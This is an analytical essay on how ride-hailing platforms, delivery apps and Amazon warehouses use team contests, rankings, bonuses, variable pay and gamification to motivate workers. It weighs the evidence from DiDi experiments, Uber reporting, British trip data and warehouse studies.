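Ai and colleagues tested a more social incentive in the southern city of Dongguan in August 2017. They texted 24,000 active drivers, inviting them to join a team contest, make friends and win money. Of the 2,343 who signed up, they randomly assigned 1,750 to 250 teams of seven and 350 to a control group without teams. They held most of the rest in reserve. The results therefore apply to the tenth of drivers who were interested enough to register.

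The researchers formed teams by similar age, by home province, by similar productivity, by mixed productivity, or at random. One volunteer in each team became captain and had to collect details such as the last digits of teammates' licence plates. About 61% of captains sent these in, and the researchers called those captains' teams "responsive".

The contest ran on five days, with a day off after each. The software paired teams of similar strength, then paired each driver with an opponent of the same rank in the other team. Whoever finished more trips that day won the individual match, and the team that won at least four of the seven matches won overall. Depending on the group, drivers received 30 yuan (about $4.50) for winning their own match, 30 yuan for being on the winning team, or 15 yuan for each.

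Drivers in teams worked 46 minutes more per day than the control group, finished 2.4 more trips and brought in 35 yuan more, an increase of 12%. In responsive teams, drivers worked 1.2 hours more and brought in 19% more. In the other teams, the gains were close to zero. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that communication strengthens a team, but the experiment did not assign which teams would be responsive. A captain who keeps asking six strangers for their licence plates, and six strangers who answer, may be people who would respond to any contest.

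The researchers' method of forming teams made no reliable difference to revenue during the contest. Drivers from the same home province were the most likely to be in responsive teams. In the two weeks after the contest, drivers teamed with others of similar age brought in 33 yuan a day more than drivers in random teams. That difference passes the usual significance test but falls just short of the researchers' own threshold after they correct for the number of comparisons.

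Two weeks later, the overall effect was half as large and only marginally significant, and after four weeks there was no reliable difference. Revenue was falling in every group by then, as it usually does on the platform when drivers gradually leave. The contest seems to have delayed this decline, mostly in responsive teams.

DiDi adopted the age and hometown methods anyway. In 2018 it ran 1,548 team contests in 180 cities with more than two million drivers, often to get enough cars on the road during national holidays. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2020) studied what made these contests succeed and credited them with raising drivers' productivity, job satisfaction and retention.

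### Rankings without prizes

The usual contest lasted a week, and DiDi then dissolved the teams. Chen and Mei (2018) registered a second experiment, *Inter-team status competition for ride sharing*, to test how far a team ranking could preserve the effect afterwards. *Virtual Teams for the Modern Workforce* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2020), a draft of the resulting paper, reports on 27,790 drivers in Beijing, Taiyuan and Kunming.

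All of these drivers joined teams of seven and spent a week competing for a cash prize against four other teams of similar strength. For the next three weeks there were no prizes. The researchers randomly divided the groups of five teams into three conditions:

- **Team ranking:** drivers could see how their team ranked against the other four, and how they ranked within their own team.
- **Individual ranking:** drivers could see only how they ranked within their team.
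- **Control:** drivers could see only their own results.

Every driver got a daily message with a link to whatever they were allowed to see. A surprise cash contest followed, and the researchers then tracked the drivers for three months. They measured retention as days worked per week because drivers on such platforms rarely delete the app when they lose interest.

During the three weeks, drivers with either ranking brought in about 35 yuan a week more than the control group, a rise of 1.7%. They also worked longer hours, according to the published version, *Virtual teams in a gig economy* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2022). The two rankings did about equally well overall, but results varied a lot between cities.

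| City | Ride requests served beforehand | Team ranking: weekly revenue | Individual ranking: weekly revenue | Team ranking: days per week, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 90% | +27 yuan (not reliable) | +56 yuan | +0.06 (not reliable) |
| Taiyuan | 90% | +58 yuan | +9 yuan (not reliable) | +0.33 |
| Kunming | 98% | +31 yuan (not reliable) | −15 yuan (not reliable) | +0.05 (not reliable) |
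| All three | | +32 yuan (marginal) | +37 yuan | +0.10 |

Ye and colleagues suggest that nothing worked in Kunming because drivers there already served nearly every request. That is plausible, but it cannot explain why the team ranking worked in Taiyuan and the individual one in Beijing, since drivers in those two cities served the same share of requests. They had not predicted any differences between cities, and with six comparisons some of the pattern may be chance.

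The team ranking had a longer-lasting effect than the individual ranking. In the surprise contest, drivers who had seen the team ranking brought in 2.5% more than the control group, while those who had seen only the individual ranking did no better. Three months later, the team-ranking group was still working 0.10 days a week more, which Ye and colleagues convert to about an hour. Taiyuan had 14% of the drivers but accounts for nearly half of this effect. Its drivers worked about three hours a week more, and neither of the other cities showed a reliable difference.

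The draft also concludes that "laggards" benefit the most from team contests, which its own figures do not support. Drivers whose earlier revenue was below their city's median improved far more than the rest, but below-median drivers in the control group, which saw no ranking, improved about as much. A driver who was ill or away during the baseline weeks will usually earn more later, whatever the app displays.

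### Belonging or pressure

In its 2018 invitation, DiDi told drivers to "say goodbye to the lonely driving work on your own". If the teams made the work less lonely, they met the need that self-determination theory calls relatedness. Drivers may also have worked the additional hours out of rivalry, or for fear of letting six teammates down. That would be introjected motivation, which tends to go with worse wellbeing.

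One result from Dongguan suggests that drivers cared about more than money. Consider a driver who wants only the prize. Under the individual rule, her own match decides whether she gets it. Under the team rule, her match matters only if her six teammates split three to three, and if each has an even chance of winning, the probability of that is

20 ÷ 2⁶ = 5/16

The team prize should therefore give her less than a third of the incentive to drive longer. Among drivers from the same home province, however, the team prize raised daily revenue by 42 yuan more than the individual prize (a marginal result) and 68 yuan more than the mixed one. Loyalty to people from home or embarrassment in front of them could explain this. But the result did not appear in any of the other four kinds of team, and the mixed prize came last when it should have fallen between the other two.

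The second experiment is weaker evidence about belonging than its title implies, because the control group had teams too. All 27,790 drivers had six teammates, whom they could phone or message. The three conditions differed in what drivers could see about other people's results, so the experiment measures the effect of comparison among people who already have a team. Only the team ranking had a lasting effect, which gives some support to the case for belonging, since both ranking groups could compare themselves with teammates. But a team ranking also adds rivals. Ye and colleagues' later analysis of 149 contests in 86 cities found that social comparison was among the main predictors of success, along with drivers' experience and similarity within teams.

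To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give one group teammates but no contest, give another a contest but no teammates, and ask both about belonging and pressure. Neither experiment had this design.

The surveys can't settle the question either. Only a quarter of participants responded after the Dongguan contest. Of those, 88% liked the contest and 79% wanted a team that would last. In 2018 the response rate was 15%, and members of teams that had won the surprise contest were more likely to reply. Of the drivers who replied that year, 74% reported a very strong sense of belonging to their team. But 41% also strongly agreed, in answer to a reversed question, that they did *not* believe they were part of it. Many had probably misread the question or were ticking the last box on every line. The draft combines the answers on belonging from all three conditions, so they don't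 show whether seeing a ranking made drivers feel closer to their teammates.

*Angry and “productive”*, a study of food-delivery drivers, describes a wider dispute among researchers over whether platforms can satisfy workers' needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness or merely simulate doing so. At DiDi, at least some of the contact between teammates was real. During the weeks without prizes, about 38% of the drivers who answered the 2018 survey talked to their teammates at least once a day, while 17% never did. Of all the drivers who answered, 35% said that teammates had given them emotional support when they were down.

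### Revenue per driver and revenue per hour

Ai and colleagues state that the additional revenue in Dongguan came mainly from longer hours. Dividing the additional 35 yuan by the additional 46 minutes gives about 46 yuan an hour, of which the driver kept 37 before paying for fuel. Ai and colleagues report hours only as changes, so we can only guess how this compares with the usual rate. The control group had brought in about 295 yuan a day before the contest. The additional time earned the usual rate if that took six and a half hours, and considerably more if it took nine.

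The prizes averaged 15 yuan per driver on each contest day, which brought drivers' total gain to about 44 yuan for 46 minutes of additional work. DiDi's 19% commission on the added revenue came to only 7 yuan. A contest like this one would therefore pay for itself only if drivers kept working more afterwards, or if having enough cars on the road was worth more to DiDi than the commission. A ranking without prizes costs the company almost nothing, and drivers' only financial gain is what they earn in the additional hours.

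Even that gain can disappear if everybody works longer. Dong, Sun and colleagues, in *The Dual Effects of Team Contest Design on On-Demand Service Work Schedules*, model a market in which each team's orders depend on its share of the active drivers:

team's orders = all orders served × (team's active drivers ÷ all active drivers)

Suppose ten teams with ten active drivers each share 200 orders an hour, or two per driver. If one team sends out two more drivers, it gets 23.5 orders instead of 20, with the extra orders mostly taken from the other teams. If every team does the same and passengers order no more rides, each team gets 20 orders again, divided among twelve drivers. In practice, demand usually grows when more cars are available, and Dong and colleagues allow for this. But demand has little room to grow in a city like Kunming, where drivers already served 98% of requests.

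Dong and colleagues conclude that team contests always benefit workers under the scheme that is best for the platform. This is partly because their model assumes that every worker must be better off in a team than when scheduling alone, which DiDi's contests did not guarantee. In the model, the platform gains when drivers misjudge the market before they join teams, and it may lose profit when they judge it accurately.

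None of these studies reports fatigue, sleep or accidents, although long hours of driving could affect all three. DiDi did limit driving to ten hours a day, and its daily messages in 2018 ended with a request to drive safely. The surveys measured satisfaction with the contests only afterwards and only among participants, so they cannot show whether drivers became happier with the job.

### Matching orders to raise earnings

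Reinforcement learning can also help drivers earn more in the hours they already work. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers in DiDi's international markets. The standard method in those markets minimizes the total distance drivers travel to pick people up. It ignores where the trip ends, so a driver may get a good fare to a suburb and then wait there for an hour.

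The new algorithm learns a value for each small area of the city, an estimate of what a driver there can expect to earn from then on. Every ten seconds it updates these values from the latest orders. Every two seconds it scores all the possible pairs of drivers and passengers, and selects the set of pairs with the highest total. In simplified form, the score is

score = P(trip is completed) × (fare + value of destination − value of current location − penalty for a distant pickup)

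The real version rescales and weights each term. Suppose a driver is in an area worth $6 and could take either of two equally close passengers, both sure to complete the trip. One would pay $12 to go to a suburb worth $3, which scores 12 + 3 − 6 = 9. The other would pay $9 to go to a station worth $11, which scores 9 + 11 − 6 = 14. The lower fare scores higher because the driver will probably find her next passenger sooner at the station.

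DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, switching each city between the old and new methods every three hours. Drivers' total income averaged 1.3% higher under the new method, weighted by the number of requests. It rose by 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities, barely changed in two others, and fell by 0.7% in a small city, where there may be too few drivers and passengers for planning ahead to help.

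This gain is much smaller than the 8.7% from the incentive programmes, but it is more clearly a gain for drivers. The study measured total income, not income per hour, but drivers had no obvious reason to work longer in the three-hour blocks that used the new method. Most of the increase therefore probably reflects better use of their time. The same method also applied to every driver in a city at any one time, so one group could not gain by taking orders from another.

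After the trial, DiDi made the algorithm its main matching method in one large city. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with others that kept the old method and estimate a 5.3% improvement. This figure is based on an undisclosed mix of measures, so drivers' income may have risen by less. Some drivers could also earn less even if drivers' total income rises, for instance if the algorithm keeps sending the same people to the suburbs, and the study does not report how the gains were distributed.

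## Uber and Lyft: earnings goals, queued rides and variable pay

DiDi let researchers randomize its team contests and publish the results. Uber and its American rival Lyft have been less open about how they keep drivers working, so much of the evidence comes from journalists, interviews and trip records that drivers obtained under data protection law. This evidence shows fairly well which methods the companies used, but not how strongly drivers responded.

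### What the 2017 investigation found

In April 2017 the *New York Times* published *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, an investigation by Noam Scheiber. Uber treated its American drivers as independent contractors, so it couldn't order them to work on a busy evening. *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017) reports that the company employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists, who experimented with video-game techniques and other ways to influence drivers. Some of these methods could keep people driving in areas where they earned less.

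The best-known technique was to show drivers an earnings goal when they tried to log off. One man who tried to stop on the morning of New Year's Day saw a message that he was $10 short of $330 in net earnings. The app prompted him to confirm that he wanted to go offline, with the button to keep driving already highlighted. There was no bonus for reaching $330, which the software had chosen because it was slightly above what he had already earned.

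Uber also offered drivers their next ride before the current one had ended. *Less Downtime* (Megan, 2016), a company blog post, promoted this as a way to skip the wait between trips and spend more time earning. Scheiber compared the feature to Netflix loading the next episode. Queued rides reduce unpaid waiting, which raises hourly pay, but they also remove the pause in which a tired driver might decide to go home.

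The app also gave out badges for things like excellent service or entertaining conversation. Drivers could at least learn something from these about how passengers saw them. It is harder to defend the practice of some male local managers, who texted drivers under women's names because they had found that more drivers responded. "Laura" might tell a driver that a concert was about to end and that he should head over. The tip could be true and useful, but the invented name worked only as long as the driver believed Laura was real.

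Scheiber also described a 2013 test at Lyft. Consultants showed one group of new drivers that they would earn about $15 an hour more by moving from a slow time, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. They told another group it was losing the same amount by staying with the slow time, and these drivers moved more of their hours to busy periods than the first group did. Lyft decided not to use the approach.

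The test relied on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The economist Iwan Barankay told Wharton Magazine that he had tried loss framing in his own experiments and found no effect. He thought that few such techniques were robust and that Uber's market power mattered more. The only alternative for a driver who dislikes Uber is Lyft, if it operates in town.

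Uber's spokesman, Michael Amodeo, replied that "any driver can stop work literally at the tap of a button". This is a good answer to a charge of coercion, but not to one of manipulation, because drivers can be manipulated while still free to stop. Scheiber's report did not establish how much longer the log-off message kept people driving, so the message may have had only a small effect.

### What the apps do now

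The evidence for the log-off message and the invented female personas dates from 2017 or earlier, so both are best treated as past practices. Queued rides are still standard. According to Uber's *How to take back-to-back trips*, requests for the next ride start to appear automatically within a few days of a driver's first trips. Each request needs the driver's acceptance, and drivers can stop all requests by going offline.

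The apps now use goals more openly. In 2026 the delivery company DoorDash introduced a tracker that suggests three weekly earnings targets based on a courier's history and shows roughly how many hours each would take. Couriers can change or ignore the target, and missing it doesn't affect their pay or the orders they get. DoorDash's *Set Your Goal. Track Your Progress. Earn With Confidence* (2026) quotes a courier from the pilot who said the tracker "helps me stay out just a bit longer", so the company evidently regards the longer hours as a selling point. The tracker might also help people plan, and DoorDash reports that couriers who tried it had a clearer idea of how their week was going.

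Status tiers with benefits have partly replaced badges. In California, drivers in the Uber Pro programme must earn their tier again every period, and Uber requires a rating of at least 4.85 for the higher tiers. In some cities, Uber has announced 5% more on certain fares for drivers in those higher tiers. Because the status expires, drivers have a reason to keep returning that a permanent badge would not give them.

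Bonuses for reaching a target are more common. Uber calls its version a Quest, and *Driver Promotions* gives the example of an extra $100 for completing 30 trips in three days. Since 2024, some Quests have counted earnings instead of trips. *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024) explains that drivers choosing a target are shown how much they earned towards one the previous week. In October 2025, Lyft began letting drivers pick the exact number of rides for its version (Bird, 2025, *New driver improvements to take your drive further*). The more rides they pick, the larger the bonus per ride.

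### How a threshold bonus works

Unlike the $330 message, a threshold bonus pays real money, but it can still lead drivers to work hours they would otherwise turn down.

Suppose a driver makes $6 per trip after fuel and other costs, and each trip takes half an hour including the wait, so she earns $12 an hour. The app offers her $45 for completing 30 trips by midnight on Sunday. Each of the first 29 trips adds $6 to her pay. The thirtieth adds $51, and the thirty-first adds $6 again.

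Her reason to keep going depends on how much she can still gain by reaching the target, and how long that will take:

hourly value of finishing = (6 × trips to go + 45) ÷ hours needed

| Trips completed | Trips to go | Money still to gain | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $225 | $15 |
| 20 | 10 | $105 | $21 |
| 25 | 5 | $75 | $30 |
| 29 | 1 | $51 | $102 |
| 30 | Target reached | $6 from the next trip | $12 |

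As a driver gets closer to earning a bonus, each remaining hour is worth more to her, because the whole bonus is paid at the end and she has fewer hours left to work for it. A perfectly rational driver would also keep going.

Now suppose she has five trips left late on Sunday, when the streets are quiet and each trip takes an hour. Without the bonus she would be earning $6 an hour, so she would go home. With it, the five trips pay $75, or $15 an hour, so she stays. The final trip pays $51 including the bonus, but over the whole week she makes $225 in 17.5 hours, an average of $12.86 an hour, which is less than a dollar above her usual rate.

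If the thirtieth request doesn't arrive before midnight, she has made $174 in the same 17.5 hours, or $9.94 an hour. Uber owes her nothing extra for the 29 trips she completed, even though several were at a time when few people wanted to drive. *Uber Quests Are Changing*, a post on the driver blog The Rideshare Guy, valued typical Quests at $1.50 to $2.25 per trip and warned readers not to fall short of the target. Only drivers who reach the target earn that extra amount.

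The same site describes a Lyft offer that paid $12 for three rides in a row, provided that the driver didn't log off, cancel or decline a request. A driver who refuses a bad second ride loses the $12, so the bonus is partly payment for giving up the right to refuse. Uber's *How the service fee promotion works* describes an offer in which the company takes only 5% of the fare for the rest of the week once a driver has completed 50 trips. The discount is worth more the earlier a driver reaches 50 trips, and almost nothing if that happens just before the week ends. Drivers near the target therefore have less reason to push through the last hours of the week, but those who reach it early have a reason to keep driving.

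### Whether drivers work toward income targets

The $330 message would be most effective if drivers already tended to work until they had earned a certain amount. Economists call this income targeting and have argued about it since 1997, when Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that New York taxi drivers quit earlier on days when they were earning more per hour. Henry Farber (2015) analysed a much larger set of New York taxi records and found that drivers mostly worked longer when pay was better.

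In *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, Gad Allon, Maxime Cohen and Wichinpong Sinchaisri (2023) used a ride-hailing platform's records to model whether people chose to drive and for how long. Better financial incentives made people more likely to start and led them to work longer. But drivers also worked less once they had reached an income goal, and the longer they had already been working, the longer they tended to continue. Allon and his colleagues call this last pattern inertia.

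These findings are consistent if an attractive rate brings a driver out to work and the money she has already made gives her a reason to stop. They also suggest why a platform might want to set its own targets. A driver with a target in mind goes home when she reaches it, and the app can delay that by repeatedly showing her a new target slightly above what she has earned.

Working to a daily earnings target can reduce a driver's income. Suppose a driver wants $150 a day and earns $25 an hour on Friday but $15 on Tuesday. He works six hours on Friday and ten on Tuesday, and makes $300. If he had split the same 16 hours evenly, he would have made $320. A message that urges him towards his target on a slow Tuesday therefore encourages him to work more when his hourly earnings are low. He would benefit more from knowing that Tuesday evening is quiet and Friday will be busy, which is the kind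 of information Uber's Earnings Estimator is meant to provide. A weekly target like DoorDash's reduces this problem, because a courier can make up for a slow day on a busy one.

Inertia matters more for queued rides. If people who are already driving tend to continue, removing the gap between trips may prolong a shift without any message. Allon and colleagues did not test this effect or any log-off message, but they estimated by simulation that a platform could use their findings to get 22% more driving for the same spending on incentives, or the same amount of driving for 30% less. Some of the money saved in the second case would otherwise have gone to drivers.

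### Pay that varies by trip and by driver

Besides adding bonuses to a known rate of pay, platforms can vary the rate itself. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, through formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about demand, location and the workers' own behaviour. Dubal spent years doing fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers in California, many of them active in labour organizing. They often compared their work to gambling. Dubal objects partly to low pay and partly to the loss of any stable link between work and earnings.

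Her account explains how such a system could work against drivers, but fieldwork among organizers can't show how much a typical driver loses. The best numbers come from Britain, where Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to a copy of their personal data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. The files included what passengers had paid, which drivers cannot see in the app.

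Until 2023, Uber's British fares depended on time and distance, and the company took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently, based on factors that Uber has only partly disclosed. The hourly figures below compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs.

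| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting time waiting for a request | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't, so most of the fall seems to come from longer waits. Drivers seem to have spent about 60% of their available time on jobs before the change and 53% after it (the first row divided by the second). More drivers or fewer passengers could have caused the longer waits under any pricing system, and Uber has little reason to prevent them because it doesn't pay for waiting time.

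Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than the overall one, but the figures support that only if £18.52 and £17.07 are not adjusted for inflation.

The mean and median shares point in different directions because the new shares vary so much. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber kept £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its average share per trip would be 25%, but its share of the total fares would be 34% (£17 of £50).

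This helps explain how Uber could make more from each hour of driving while its mean share stayed the same. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour on a job, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing doesn't account for all of that increase, because the earlier period starts in January 2020, when Uber was still taking 20%, and includes the pandemic.

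BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reported that Uber did not recognize the figures, called some of the claims "totally false", and maintained that its weekly average share had been stable for several years. Uber also said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. The two sides partly measure different things, since Uber leaves out passenger discounts and some fees when it calculates its share. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company also said that British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or the same people drive for longer.

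The study is limited because its 258 drivers volunteered, and people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to do so. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) used trip data from 2017 to 2024 and found that platforms kept an average of 30%, but that figure has no before-and-after comparison either.

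Two drivers can earn different amounts because they work in different places or accept different trips, so the British data do not prove that Uber sets pay according to who the driver is. The best evidence of personalization comes from the company's chief executive, who told investors in February 2024 that Uber was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. He described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". To test whether this lowers anyone's pay, researchers would need to see what the software offers two drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

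A driver who needs a certain income may work longer when pay falls. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, presents 11 workers' accounts. Khurram, a London driver, went from working ten hours a day to twelve and sleeps at least two hours less. Another, Mehmet, used to go out to earn a certain amount and now leaves it "to fate". The report is a campaign document that calls for a ban on dynamic pay, so its accounts show what can happen to drivers but don't establish how common it is.

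### Do orders slow down near a bonus?

In a study from India, *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services, and 21 other people, including platform executives, researchers and union representatives. Orders reportedly slowed just as a worker approached the threshold for a bonus, and workers believed that the platforms did this to stop them from reaching it. Dubal heard a similar account from a California driver who was one ride short of a $100 bonus and waited about 45 minutes in a busy area for the last request.

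The platform would have an incentive to do this, since passing the thirtieth trip in the example above to a different driver saves it $45. But an incentive doesn't show that the software acts on it, and nobody in the Indian study measured the waits. Drivers often approach a target at the end of a shift or a bonus period, when demand may be falling and other drivers are chasing the same bonus. They also remember a 20-minute wait more easily when $45 depends on it. Researchers could settle the question with trip records like those in the British study, by comparing waiting times for drivers just below a threshold with those for drivers just above it, in the same area and at the same hour.

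The interviews are more reliable evidence of how little the workers understood. Many assumed that a team leader or "a team in Bangalore" decided who got which orders. Kumar and Narayanan also discuss earlier research in which platforms changed bonus targets unpredictably, and recommend that platforms set fixed terms and give 7 to 14 days' notice of any change. Some accounts were favourable. An electrician who had failed to find customers on his own could support his family and pay off his debts through platform work. One interviewee described platforms that automatically log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue.

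### Drivers who enjoy the work

Many drivers like this work, especially its flexibility. M. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used Uber's records to estimate how much drivers gain from choosing their hours. They used the times each driver chose to work to infer the lowest pay that driver would accept at different hours. The gap between actual pay and this minimum was more than twice as large as it would have been under less flexible arrangements. One of the researchers worked for Uber, but the result is plausible, because a driver who has to collect a child from school would want much more pay to work at that hour than on a free evening.

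The management scholar Lindsey Cameron studied what drivers do with that freedom by interviewing them and working as a driver herself. *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022) describes two games that drivers invent. Some try to give every passenger a good ride and enjoy the conversation and the ratings. Others try to make the most money in the least time, and keep their dealings with passengers short. *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) argues that the apps win drivers' consent by offering them constant but narrow choices, such as whether to accept a ride or follow a suggestion to move. Drivers came to see themselves as skilful and kept driving, whether they went along with the software or tried to manipulate it.

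Enjoyment is good evidence about welfare, and critics of these platforms sometimes give it too little weight. But it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a gambler may enjoy a slot machine that exploits his poor sense of the odds. We also learn more from Cameron's interviews about people who drive than about those who tried it and left.

A more important test is whether drivers would still enjoy the game if they understood the system. The games that drivers invent mostly pass. A driver who likes talking to passengers would still like it after learning how the app assigns them, and one who is trying to earn more per hour would play better if he knew the pay formula. The $330 message probably fails, because it motivates drivers only if they treat an arbitrary number as a goal.

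Variable pay can also spoil the games that drivers enjoy. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay the next year. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but the one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, the year dynamic pricing arrived. Much of what experienced drivers knew about which trips paid well had probably stopped being true. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could in principle learn the new patterns. However, the model used more than 60 facts about each trip, and Uber can change the formula again.

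## Games at work: warehouses, factories and sales floors

Unlike a ride-hailing app, which can't order drivers to stay out and has to make another trip attractive, a warehouse can set its workers' shifts, measure their speed and dismiss the slow ones. Some employers have also added gamification, which means using points, badges, levels, rankings or contests at work. *'MissionRacer'* (Bensinger, 2019), a *Washington Post* report, links the spread of gamification in low-skill jobs to low unemployment, which had pushed up wages and attrition.

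### Amazon's games and the rates beneath them

Amazon began offering games at one warehouse in late 2017 and had them in five by May 2019. The players are pickers, who take goods from shelves to fill orders, and stowers, who put goods onto shelves. Robots bring the shelves to them. A small screen at the workstation shows a racing car, a dragon or a half-built castle, and the game progresses as the worker scans items. Individuals, teams or whole floors can compete, and players earn points and virtual badges. According to The Hustle's *Amazon is using virtual pets to entice warehouse workers*, the company was expanding the programme to 20 states in 2021, with up to six games and with virtual pets that workers could buy with their winnings.

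In a statement printed in RetailWire's *Amazon is not playing games (oh, yes it is)*, Amazon said employees can switch games, play anonymously or not play at all. It also told Bensinger that it doesn't monitor the results or penalize people who don't play.

The work rate is mandatory. The scans that move the racing car also measure how fast each person works, and Amazon can fire or reassign people who are too slow, though it says it coaches them. Employees at several sites told Bensinger that the expected rate had risen from 100 items an hour to 300 and then to nearly 400 as robots replaced walking. At 400 an hour, a picker has nine seconds per item. One woman said she had sometimes reached nearly 500 while racing a car against other pickers.

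A voluntary game can therefore put pressure on people who don't play, especially if managers judge workers against one another. An American delivery-station worker told Redman (2026), in *Amazon workers in coventry*, that the company constantly punishes the slowest 5%. That is one worker's claim, but suppose a warehouse with 100 pickers did use such a rule. The tenth slowest picker would be safe. If five of the nine people slower than her started playing and overtook her, she would become the fifth slowest and get a warning, although her own speed hadn't changed.

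A fixed target avoids this problem only if the employer doesn't raise it. Gabe Zichermann, a gamification consultant, told Bensinger that employers can raise the number of tasks needed for a gold star from 20 to 22 and then 25 without anyone noticing. Amazon workers who played the games said the games made the work less tedious, which matters in a ten-hour shift, but Bensinger gives no figures on whether they stayed in the job longer.

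### What workers see and what managers decide

When workers describe the job, they talk more about the tracking that supplies the games with data than about the games themselves. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, and on interviews with 16 of them from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. People who go online to discuss their job may have more complaints than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence of how the system works than of how many workers dislike it.

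Each worker scans her badge at the start of a shift. Software calculates her hourly rate from the items and shelves she scans, and shows it on her screen all day. In the online discussions, workers said that newly hired pickers were expected to pick over 200 items an hour, and that the peak-season rate was 420. One worker said the displayed rate fluctuated constantly, and that there was too much pressure over a number that wasn't even accurate. Another said that managers could treat 99.6% of the target as underperformance, and that he had to make up for his 15-minute break. At 300 items an hour, that would mean 75 more items.

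The software also records "time off task", which is a gap of more than a few minutes between scans. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. The record is often wrong, because a scanner may log someone out or a conveyor may stop. A manager then asks the worker what happened and decides whether to clear the record or give a warning.

This gives managers a lot of power. When the system recorded an hour of one woman's work as a break, her managers believed that she had been working, and she credited her decent relationship with them. Another worker said some managers edited the records to hide hours and make their department look more productive. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers saw the manager as more unpredictable than the software. That differs from ride-hailing, where a driver may have nobody to appeal to. It also means a warehouse could make its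 tracking fairer without new software, by giving workers a reliable way to correct their records.

Managers can come to see people as numbers too. A worker who helped run picking said that on busy days she sometimes left one person picking for ten hours and forgot even to say hello. Amazon seems aware of the risk, since it asks staff in surveys whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person.

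### Games that workers invent

Workers played games long before employers designed any for them. The best-known account is *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) by the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in an American factory. The factory paid more for output above a quota, and the operators made a game of beating the quota, which they called "making out". They improvised tools and sped up their machines. Burawoy found himself working hard although nobody forced him to, and he didn't think the extra money explained it.

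He argued that by playing the game, workers come to consent to the terms of their work. Someone who is trying to beat a quota by the end of a shift has to accept the quota as the rule of the game. She thinks about her tools and her next piece instead of whether the quota is fair or who profits from the extra output. Winning relieves her boredom and earns her respect. The game also makes operators rivals, so they take out on one another frustration they might have directed at management. This is why managers often tolerate such games.

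The argument explains something that pay and fear do not, but it can be overstated. People can play by the rules during a shift and dispute them afterwards. Redman recounts that Amazon workers in Coventry, England, have gone on strike, and that in 2024 they narrowly lost a vote on union recognition.

Cheon and Erickson apply Burawoy's idea to the tricks that warehouse workers use against the tracking system:

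- A stower with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten away in a pile. The software registers ten very fast stows.
- A picker prints the barcodes for items and shelves and scans them in one place, without walking to each shelf first.
- Another picks a large batch of chocolate bars early to build up her rate before she has to fetch popcorn machines.
- A stower who needs a few minutes' rest asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for him, so that the system doesn't record him as idle.

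Cheon and Erickson class most of these tricks as resistance that also involves consent, because the workers deceive the software but still aim for a high rate. That fits the stower, who was proud of his trick, but it fits less well for the picker, who said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate. In Burawoy's factory, the winners earned more and the operators felt that nobody pushed them. At Amazon, a worker who loses the game may lose her job, so some of what looks like consent is probably fear.

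Games designed by employers and games invented by workers can both speed up work, but the ones workers invent also give them some control over how they do it. Critics have used the phrase "chocolate-covered broccoli" for designs like Amazon's racing-car game, which leaves the task unchanged.

### A sales contest that not everyone wanted

If part of the pleasure of a game comes from choosing it, a game imposed by management might not work the same way. *Mandatory Fun* (Mollick and Rothbard, 2013) tested this at a start-up that sold discount deals from local businesses. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers emailed 448 salespeople, and strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* reports that they studied 242. The staff were 25 on average and had typically worked there for about six months.

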